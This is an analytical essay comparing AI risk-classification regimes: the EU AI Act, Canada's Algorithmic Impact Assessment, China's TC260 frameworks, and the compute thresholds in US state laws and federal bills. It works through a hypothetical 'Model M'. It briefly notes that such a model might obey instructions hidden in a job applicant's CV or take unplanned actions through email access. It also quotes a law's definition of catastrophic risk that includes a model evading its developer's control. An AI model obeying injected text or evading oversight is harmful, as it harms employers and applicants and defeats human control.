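A provider wouldn't avoid the high-risk level by being vague about what its system is for. Suppose a company sells a chatbot built on Model M as an assistant for any office task. If its materials present the chatbot as suitable for everything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, and the chatbot would be high-risk. Terms of service that forbid using the chatbot for hiring wouldn't change this if the sales video showed it picking the best of fifty CVs.

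The Commission's reading is broad, and a court might not accept it. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but under this reading a use that is merely feasible and foreseeable can count as intended because the provider failed to rule it out. However, if providers could keep a system off the list by staying silent about its uses, those with the most widely usable products would have the least reason to describe them clearly.

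If the provider rules out use in hiring and an employer turns the chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants anyway, the employer may take on the legal duties of a provider. Under the text as amended by the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, the original provider must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

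AI agents, which carry out chains of actions with little supervision, make it harder to tell where one system ends and another begins. A hiring product might use one agent to extract facts from CVs, a second to compare those facts with the job description and a third to book interviews. On their own, the first and third agents would probably be exempt. But the European Commission assesses linked agents as a single system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so the whole product would be high-risk. Otherwise a provider could avoid the rules by splitting its software into harmless-looking parts. A scheduling tool that is separate and doesn't affect who gets an interview can remain exempt.

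### How often the answer is clear

*AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, published in 2023 by the German initiative appliedAI, is the best-known attempt to apply the Act's categories to real products. The study, which predates the final law, classified 106 AI systems used in business functions. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk. The other 40% were unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Many of the unclear cases concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement or product safety.

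With two systems in five left undecided, the test isn't very predictable. But the share would probably be lower today, because appliedAI was working from draft legislation without the Commission's examples. The CV examples alone would settle some of the employment cases. The sample also wasn't representative of all AI systems, so the percentages are a poor estimate of how much of the market the Act will regulate.

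The study also measured only how often one group of assessors couldn't reach an answer. It didn't measure whether separate groups would reach the same answer, which is what consistency means for a company that sells the same product in several countries. Testing that would require giving the same product descriptions to several independent assessors, ideally including both providers and national authorities, and counting the disagreements. Those would probably cluster around phrases such as "materially influence", which the exceptions depend on. The draft guidance chapter on Annex III alone runs to almost 150 pages, which suggests how much there is to interpret.

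### What a list of purposes leaves out

The main objection to this method is that Article 6 doesn't require the provider to estimate how severe or likely a harm would be. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether a bakery uses it on six people or a recruitment platform uses it on millions. The Australian grid, by contrast, gives the same flaw a higher rating when it affects far more people. Article 6 also treats ranking software with years of clean bias tests the same as software that nobody has tested.

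The European Commission states that the exceptions involve no separate assessment of whether a system poses a significant risk, or any risk, beyond the four conditions. A system that meets one of them is exempt even though "certain risks might remain". A system whose purpose isn't on the list doesn't become high-risk by the listed-use route, however likely or severe the harm.

Nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images, show how slowly a list can be updated. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but lawmakers didn't add an explicit ban until July 2026, after the apps had spread, and it took effect that December. The Commission has to review Annex III every year, which should help with new uses, but a review can address a problem only after somebody has noticed it.

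The reply is that a company can work out its risk level in advance from facts it already has. It knows what its product is for, but could only guess how many applicants a future customer might treat unfairly. Discrimination is hard to quantify, so an estimate for the ranking software could look precise without being reliable. A company also can't lower its rating by promising controls, as a project manager could in the Australian pilot. The classification has the same effect in every EU country.

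Lawmakers did consider severity and likelihood in general terms when they chose the uses for the list. Once a system is classed as high-risk, its provider must assess and reduce its particular risks, and certain organisations that use listed systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start. The level therefore mainly triggers a proper risk assessment. A rough test is good enough for that purpose, provided that the consequences of misclassifying a system are modest. The bakery's supplier may do more paperwork than the danger warrants, but the maker of a biased ranking tool is unlikely to avoid scrutiny by giving a low estimate of the harm.

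For hiring software, the reply seems stronger than the objection. The reply is weaker for general-purpose systems, because their stated purpose is a poor guide to how people use them. The ban on nudification apps partly accounts for this. It covers both systems built to produce nudified images and systems for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose makers lack adequate safeguards. An ordinary image generator can therefore be illegal even if nobody intended it to undress people.

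## Scoring uses by questionnaire and by factors in Canada and China

Under the European test, a system's risk level depends mostly on its purpose. Canadian federal departments instead answer 65 questions about a system and add up the points. China's main AI standards body has proposed grading a system by where and how widely people use it and by how capable it is.

### The Canadian questionnaire

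Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment has been compulsory since April 2019, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). A federal department must complete this questionnaire before it uses software to make or support an administrative decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A private employer doesn't have to complete the questionnaire, but a federal department that bought the applicant-ranking software probably would.

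The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* dates from May 2026. Its risk questions fall into six areas. The last column of the table gives invented scores for a department that uses the ranking software.

| Area | Questions | Maximum score | Ranking software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
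| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 27 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 35 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 98 |

The project questions cover the reasons for automating and the people affected, such as people with disabilities. The system questions cover what the software can do and who built it. The algorithm questions cover whether its results can be explained and whether it keeps learning while in use. For the impact questions, officials assess the possible effects on rights, health, money and the environment, how long those effects last and whether they are reversible. The data questions cover personal information, security classification and steps to reduce bias.

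Impact and data together account for 63% of the points. The question about the type of decision is worth more than half as much as all nine questions about the algorithm combined. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Treasury Board set the points by judging each question's significance relative to the others, and gave more points to systems that use personal data.

The total, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. The table combines the official score bands with the rules on expert review from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

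| Level | Impact | Score | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% | Not required |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert |
| III | High | 51–75% | At least one expert |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | Required, with more consultation expected |

The department then has to meet the requirements for its level, listed in an appendix to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. As the level rises, the department needs more demanding peer review and has to involve people more in the decisions. Other duties are the same at every level, including consulting the department's lawyers before development starts, testing the system, monitoring its results, and giving people a way to challenge a decision.

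Adding up points can hide a single severe danger. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision, and no points in the other four areas, would have 60 points, or 36%, which would put it at Level II. No real system would score quite like that, but the weighting also matters in less extreme cases. A system with no points for data can't score above 67%, so it can't reach Level IV. Software that helps officials decide whether an airline's planes are fit to fly would score few points for personal information, even though an error could kill hundreds of people.

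### How mitigation lowers the level

Departments also answer 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77 points. Four of these cover consultation with the people affected and other interested groups. The other 37 cover measures such as checks on data quality, audit trails, a way to appeal and privacy protection. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat combines the two scores as follows:

- current score = raw score, if mitigation is below 80% of its maximum
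- current score = raw score × 0.85, if mitigation is at 80% or above

The ranking software's 98 points are 58% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If the department has at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, it gets the deduction, which lowers the score to 83.3 points, or 49.3%, and moves the software to Level II. With fewer points, it gets no deduction and the software stays at Level III.

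This all-or-nothing rule is hard to justify as a measure of risk. One more mitigation point can't make much difference to how applicants fare, but here it changes the level. A department with 30 mitigation points gets the same result as one with none, even though it has presumably done more to protect people.

The deduction is a percentage of the raw score, so it lowers the highest scores the most. In whole percentages, it moves systems with raw scores of 26–29% from Level II to Level I, 51–58% from Level III to Level II, and 76–88% from Level IV to Level III. Systems in about half of the Level IV band can therefore avoid the strictest requirements. A system with the maximum raw score would have 85% after the deduction and stay at Level IV.

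Rewarding mitigation makes sense because a ranking tool with a working appeals process is less dangerous than one without. But the level also determines which measures are compulsory. Carrying out the measures required at Level III can lower a system's level only after the department completes a new assessment. If the new answers took the mitigation score past 80%, the system could drop to Level II, where some of the measures that helped lower its level might no longer be compulsory. The questionnaire would be safer if it based the level on the raw score and reported the effect of mitigation separately, as current Australian practice does with inherent risk.

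### Whether departments score themselves too low

The officials who answer the questions work for the department that will have to meet the requirements, so they have a reason to choose low-scoring answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat makes this easier by telling them to select the option with the lowest score if they don't know the answer to a question. Australian officials, by contrast, have to choose the higher rating when they are unsure.

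In the ranking example, suppose officials don't know the answers to questions that gave the software 14 of its 98 points, and the lowest options on those questions are worth nothing. The score falls to 84 points, or 49.7%, and the software drops to Level II before anyone has considered mitigation. The department would face lighter requirements because it knew less about the software it bought. This could happen when an outside supplier keeps the software's training data and methods confidential.

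The rule is more reasonable at the start of a project, when many details are still undecided. Departments complete the questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system they built. But the instruction about unknown answers makes no exception for the second assessment, when an unknown answer is a much worse sign.

The government has several other safeguards against scores that are too low. Departments have to publish the final results on the Open Government Portal, and they should be ready to provide documents that support their answers. The Treasury Board's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance and helps departments interpret the questions. Departments also have to review their assessments on a schedule and update them when a system's functions or scope change. The government advises them to review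 more often if a system affects many people or is at Level III or IV.

Publication is probably the most useful of these, because it lets journalists, researchers and people affected by a decision challenge an answer. Peer review is less useful for catching scores that are too low. It starts at Level II, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I avoids the experts who might have noticed the mistake.

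Departments have a clear incentive to score low, but it is hard to say how often they do. According to the World Privacy Forum, those that have completed assessments include the departments responsible for employment, transport and veterans, and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. But there doesn't seem to be a published count of systems at each level, or a study in which independent assessors answered the questions again and compared results.

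Such a study would be fairly cheap. The questionnaire is available under an open licence and the results are public, so researchers could choose twenty systems, ask departments for the supporting documents and have two outside teams score each system. If the departments consistently gave lower scores than both teams did, that would suggest bias. If the two teams also disagreed, the questions would be part of the problem.

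Comparisons over time would be harder because the questionnaire keeps changing. In 2023 the government added an assessment of how systems affect particular groups, including by gender and age. The 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and officials have since added 14 and 7 more, respectively. A system that scored 48% in 2024 might be as risky as one that scored 52% in 2026.

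### China's three factors

China's grading principles come from a technical committee on cybersecurity known as TC260, which Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call the country's most influential AI standards body. It released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. The first version, from 2024, had only introduced the idea of grading AI systems. The second named three factors, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards:

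- the application setting, meaning where and for what people use the AI
- its level of intelligence
- the scale of use

The framework has five levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk.

Unlike the European list of purposes, these factors include scale, so the ranking software could have a lower risk level at a bakery than on a large recruitment platform. The level could also rise if the supplier replaced a simple scoring program with Model M, even if the employer kept using the software for the same purpose.

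But the list of factors doesn't include a way to combine them. An assessor would need to know whether very wide use can offset a low level of intelligence, and how many users count as wide use. MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025) describes the 2025 framework as exploring strategies for grading risk, which is a fair description of its progress.

TC260 published the third version of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026. It keeps the same three factors and has a three-page appendix on grading. It also puts more emphasis on AI agents, with a separate appendix on managing their risks. The framework isn't binding law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed on state television, compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

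### From principles to standards

Under TC260's draft guide from January, *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), an organisation planning an AI application would identify its risks and set its risk level using factors that include the setting and the level of intelligence. The organisation would then rate the safety maturity of everyone who will build or operate the application. Each of them would need a maturity level at least as high as the application's risk level.

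Suppose the ranking software is at the third of the five risk levels. The software firm has reached maturity level three, but the employer that will run the software has reached only level two. Under the draft, the employer would have to improve its safety work or let a more capable organisation run the software. Canada's requirements apply mainly to the system and the decision process, whereas this rule could bar an organisation from running a system that a more capable one would be allowed to run.

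The method itself is the subject of a draft national standard that TC260 released on 15 July 2026. China Briefing, a publication for foreign businesses, describes it in two steps. An assessor first classifies the application by its setting, its task and its intelligence. Tasks include generating content, supporting decisions and controlling something autonomously. The assessor then sets one of five levels based on how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be. An appendix lists risks in five areas:

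- computer systems and networks
- information
- the physical world
- people's thinking, along with wider knock-on effects
- ethics

The strictest result sets the overall level, as in the Australian procedure. This avoids the main weakness of the Canadian total, in which low ratings elsewhere can offset a severe danger. But one overcautious answer can raise the level of the whole application.

The framework counts scale as a factor, but scale isn't one of the draft's three dimensions. Scale would presumably affect the severity rating, as it does in the Australian grid.

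The draft is more specific than the framework, but it still relies heavily on judgement. China Briefing describes the grading step as a comprehensive assessment of probability and severity, so two Chinese assessors could agree on every fact about an application and still disagree about whether its risk is "relatively serious" or "major". Canada's questionnaire leaves much less room for disagreement, because the same 106 answers always produce the same level.

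The standard may not be final for some time. Digital Policy Alert's *China* lists the consultation as open until 13 September 2027, which makes it unusually long at 14 months. Chinese standards of this type are normally recommended rather than mandatory, but China Briefing notes that regulators often use them to judge whether companies comply with binding laws. State-owned companies may also require suppliers to follow the standard before any law requires it.

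A separate industry standard with a different scale was due to take effect on 1 November 2026. *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (宋, 2026) reports that it has four levels of risk, from low to severe, based on the degree of impact. A small financial loss or limited damage to an organisation's reputation is a low risk. A risk is severe if it could stop an organisation's key business or leak its critical data. These examples concern harm to organisations, so they would be a poor guide for the ranking software, which could treat thousands of applicants unfairly without costing the employer anything.

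Chinese companies also have a reason to aim for a low level. China Briefing advises them to learn the grading rules early and design their products around a target level. That could make products safer, for example if a company gives people more control over decisions, but it could also encourage companies to describe their products in whatever way gets the lowest grade. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, an official at a research institute that helped draft the 2026 framework, described a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. If regulators carry out enough spot checks, this would be a stronger safeguard than Canada's, since someone outside the company would examine low grades as well as high ones.

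### The use and the power of the model

The two methods differ most clearly in how they treat a more powerful model. Suppose a Canadian department replaces the simple program inside its ranking software with Model M. Because the applicants, the decision and the data stay the same, the change would mainly affect the answers to questions about the system and the algorithm, which are worth 32 of the 169 points. Even if those answers went from the lowest possible score to the highest, the total would rise by only 19 percentage points.

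In China, intelligence is one of the main factors, so the same replacement could matter much more. Under TC260's January draft, if the setting, level of intelligence or scale of service changes significantly after launch, the operator has to test whether the original safety design still works, and return to the planning stage if it doesn't. According to the Government of Canada, a Canadian department has to complete a new assessment after a "significant modification", but the department could argue that a new model doing the same job isn't one.

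China's approach makes more sense for general-purpose models. A simple program can only score the applications it receives, but Model M might also follow instructions that an applicant has hidden in a CV, or take actions nobody planned if it has access to the employer's email. These dangers come from combining a capable model with a particular use, so an assessor who looked at only the model or only the use could miss them.

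But "intelligence" is difficult to measure. China Briefing says the draft standard covers both capability and autonomy under this factor, and a system can have much of one and little of the other. Model M is highly capable, but it has little autonomy if it only drafts letters for a recruiter to check. A crude program that automatically rejects half of all applicants has much more autonomy and could do more harm. Without an agreed test for each quality, assessors could reasonably disagree about which system should get the higher grade.

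Canada's questions are easier to answer because most concern facts a department can look up, such as whether a system uses personal information. This approach suits ordinary government software, where the main danger is an unfair or mistaken decision. Neither method would give Model M a risk level when its training finished, because the Canadian questionnaire assesses a decision and the Chinese draft assesses an application.

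## Training compute as the legal line for a frontier model

Laws on frontier models start from a model's training rather than its use, unlike the Canadian and Chinese methods. They impose duties when the number of arithmetic operations used in training exceeds a fixed threshold. The threshold is 10^25 in the European Union and 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois.

### Why lawmakers count operations

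A developer can forecast how much compute it will use to train a model because it has to reserve thousands of chips for months. Before training, it can't know how well the finished model will find software flaws or plan an experiment. A compute threshold therefore lets a company work out its legal position in advance and lets regulators prepare before the model's release.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, directs the officials who review its definition of a frontier model to aim for tests that developers can apply early, that are simple and that outsiders can verify (reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Training compute meets the first two criteria fairly well. It does less well on verification because the company holds the records, but outsiders can often make a rough estimate from a model's size or the number of chips in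 a data centre.

Compute has also tracked capability. When the EU drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, used 90–99% of all training compute, according to an essay by the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff. Developers who used more compute at this stage trained larger models on more data, and those models were reliably more capable.

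### Counting the operations for Model M

The usual estimate for the first stage is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from, each a word or part of a word. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only the active ones.

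Suppose Model M has 200 billion active parameters and its developer trains it on 50 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

Someone who knows the number and speed of the chips, how heavily they were used and the dates of the run could check this total without knowing anything about the model. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would take about 87 days to reach it.

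The developer then uses another 5 × 10^25 operations on later training. Part of this is fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. The rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. This brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

| Point in training | Total operations | EU line (10^25) | State lines (10^26) |
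|---|---|---|---|
| One-sixth of the way through first training | 1 × 10^25 | Reached | Below |
| End of first training | 6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| End of later training | 1.1 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

Model M reaches the compute threshold in the state laws four-fifths of the way through its later training. If the developer planned to stop slightly earlier, at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, it would have almost the same model but no duties under those laws for that model.

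Results this close to a line depend on what each law counts. All three states count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The AI Act also counts compute used to generate synthetic data (AI-generated training material), which the state definitions don't mention. If Model M's total were 9.5 × 10^25 and its developer had used another 10^25 to generate synthetic data, the developer could argue that the model was still below the state line.

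A similar question is whether developers must count the computing used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about six. If all of Model M's later training were reinforcement learning and the developer counted only the learning, it would report 3.75 × 10^25 operations for that training instead of 5 × 10^25. The model's total would then be 9.75 × 10^25, which is below the line. The states' phrase, "computing for" reinforcement learning, most naturally includes both parts, but the laws don't say so explicitly.

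California and New York define a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the line. A small firm therefore wouldn't qualify by lightly fine-tuning another developer's frontier model the size of Model M. Because the definition includes intended use, Model M's developer becomes a frontier developer when it starts the first run if it already plans the later training.

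### The European presumption

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That would be hard to establish for every new model, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. It then has to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

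The developer can try to rebut the presumption by submitting evidence with its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties continue to apply, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Model M would have little chance, given its skills in coding and biology. A video generator trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would have a better chance, but it might not need the procedure, because it is unclear whether video generators count as general-purpose models (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

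The Commission can also designate a model below the line as a systemic risk, based on its capabilities. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) points out that the state laws give officials no such power. The compute count therefore determines whether a model is a frontier model in the three states. In Europe it determines who has to produce the evidence, and officials there can override it in either direction.

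### Three states with one number

Under SB 53, any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. It must publish a short report with each new model, covering basics such as the model's intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. If a frontier developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model.

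If Model M's developer earned $200 million last year, it would have to provide only the short report and the incident reports. The revenue test spares smaller companies the cost of the full framework, but it doesn't measure danger, because Model M could give the same help with a pathogen however much its developer earned.

AGORA's copy of the law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes in a single incident. The first is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The second is more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

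- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

This definition determines what developers must look for but doesn't affect which models the law covers. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the law even if it can give expert-level help with a nerve agent. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models and models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

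The definition also leaves out much of what worried US officials about Claude Mythos 5. If a criminal directs Model M step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the attack has human oversight, and the clause on expert help covers only the four kinds of weapon. The law would probably not treat the risk of such an attack as catastrophic, no matter how many patients died.

The law sets a baseline for marginal risk by letting developers disregard information that people could already get, in much the same form, from public sources such as chemistry textbooks. Those sources can't be foundation models, which is roughly the law's term for general-purpose models. Developers therefore can't justify a new model's risk by arguing that a rival's chatbot or their own previous model already provides the same information. This guards against the series of small increases in risk that Ziosi and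 colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, according to a client alert on JD Supra. It also covered models trained on the outputs of such a model if their computing cost more than $5 million. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that lawmakers then agreed to replace the cost tests with California's $500 million revenue test. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's compute count and definition of catastrophic risk, and has no clause on models trained on other models' outputs.

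Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which uses the same compute line, revenue test and three kinds of dangerous conduct. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states.

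| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework from 2028 |

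### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier models in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

The first version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress on 23 July, started from the states' compute line and added more tests of company size (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have had to publish reports on its models and report incidents. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, the next tier covered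 companies with $50 million in revenue that had spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months, and they would have needed a published safety framework, a yearly audit and registration. The top tier started at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

Counting spending makes sense because AI companies often spend far more than they earn. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in development costs would be "large" under the July bill but not under any of the state laws. Under a simpler test in a June federal draft, a company counted as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That test would have excluded a start-up with billions from investors and no product to sell yet.

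The July bill also closed the gap on cyberattacks. It used the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but its definition of catastrophic risk included helping to develop or release a "cyber weapon", so it would have applied whether or not a human directed the attack. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three.

The other two proposals would impose stricter requirements on frontier models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state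 protections.

A badly placed line would do more harm under these bills than under the state laws. The developer of a harmless model above the line has to do some paperwork in California, but could face months of delay under a licensing system. A dangerous model below the line would reach the public without the approval the system is meant to require.

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Training compute is the most obvious input to limit, so it could one day be used to cap the size of frontier models as well as to identify them.

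### How many models will cross each line

Developers have been using more compute every year, so more and more models cross a fixed legal line. To forecast how many will, Kumar and Manning projected the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year, and estimated how much of it developers would use to train models for release. They divided that amount among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

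| Year | All models above 10^25 by year's end | All models above 10^26 by year's end | That year's new models within a factor of 10 of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), gives similar numbers. If trends continued, about 30 models would be above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 total is 61 in the conservative scenario, where investment levels off, and 528 in the aggressive scenario, where a single computing cluster costs about $1 trillion by then. Both forecasts rely on the same database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

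The most recent published counts seem to date from mid-2025. Kumar and Manning report about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 and two above 10^26 in April of that year. Sexton reports at least 30 models above the European line and a handful above 10^26 in June. The April total included six models from the previous two months. At that rate, there would have been about 55 by the end of the year, which is above the median forecast but within the interval. The forecasts for 2026 have not yet been checked in this way.

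The number of models a regulator will have to supervise may differ from both the forecasts and the counts. Some of the counted models are available only in China, and others may not be general-purpose. The database also misses models, especially those well below the frontier, so the median forecasts are probably too low. Epoch AI counts the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, but a law might treat them as two.

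Under the state laws, a large developer writes one framework for all its frontier models, so the workload does not grow in proportion to the number of models. The European Commission has a harder job because its compute threshold is ten times lower and it may have to consider a separate rebuttal for each model.

### A line that moves with the largest run

The last column of the table shows how many new models a law would cover each year if it applied only to models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The median stays at 14 to 16, so the regulator's workload would hardly change. In Kumar and Manning's illustration, a regulator looks up the largest existing run and uses it to set the line for every model trained over the next three months.

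If the largest run so far took 10^27 operations, the line would be at 10^26, and Model M, at 1.1 × 10^26, would be just above it. If a rival then trained a model with 2 × 10^27 operations, the line would move to 2 × 10^26. A model trained the following quarter with the same compute and capabilities as Model M would be exempt.

A relative line therefore suits dangers that come from a model being ahead of all others, such as an ability that defenders of computer systems have never faced, but not dangers that depend on a fixed level of skill. Model M's help with a pathogen is just as useful to a terrorist after another company has trained a bigger model. A relative line also depends on knowing the size of the largest training run, which its developer may keep secret. And other companies couldn't tell years ahead whether a planned model would be covered.

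### What the count misses

The simplest problem with a compute line is that training becomes more efficient. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. After one year, a developer could match Model M with 3.7 × 10^25 operations, below the state line. After three years, it would need only about 4 × 10^24, below the European line too. The model would be just as dangerous, and many more companies could afford to train it.

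A faster way to get below the line is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". The essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed about 3% of the compute. Suppose Model M's developer distills it into a student with 20 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations, about a hundredth of Model M's total. The student is therefore far below every line, even though it inherits much of what Model M learned.

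The state laws count the compute used to modify an existing model, but a student model, which is trained on another model's outputs, is arguably a new one. New York's original clause on student models would have directly covered any whose compute cost more than $5 million. In Europe, the Commission could still designate a student model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities.

The laws do count compute used to train a model to reason, but they give each operation the same weight as one from the first stage of training, even though it can have a much larger effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while o1, which OpenAI probably built on it, scored 77%. The essay estimates that the reasoning training used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's first stage. Spending the same compute on a longer first stage would barely have changed performance.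 Reinforcement learning raised the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as the first stage.

A law could in principle give more weight to operations used in reasoning training, but nobody has a reliable formula for their effect, which depends on how strong the model already is and how good the training tasks are.

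The count also stops when training ends, although a model can keep computing for as long as a user is willing to pay. To answer, a model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 4 × 10^11 per token for Model M. A hundred attempts at a hacking task, each 100,000 tokens long, would take 4 × 10^18 operations. This is less than a ten-millionth of the compute used to train the model, but the model may succeed on the hundredth attempt after failing on the first. Tools can also make a model more capable without further training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a general model a much more capable programmer by connecting it to other software.

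### Compute as a first filter

The best defence of a compute line is that it only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, which can then be given better tests. Koessler and colleagues would use it this way. Epoch AI's essay also supports this use, on the expectation that the most advanced capabilities will keep appearing in the models with the most compute.

In rough terms, SB 53 requires large companies whose models cross the compute line to apply their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain what they do when a model reaches them. The developer must assess whether the model is dangerous and publish a summary of the results, because crossing the compute line does not itself show that it is.

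A filter that picks out a harmless model causes some unnecessary testing, but missing a dangerous model is more serious because the later tests may never happen. The European law can correct both mistakes, since developers can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the line. The state laws limit unnecessary testing through the revenue test but have no remedy for missed models. The defence of compute as a filter is therefore considerably stronger for the European line than for the American ones. For example, the Commission could designate a capable student model that falls below the line, but the state laws would miss it.

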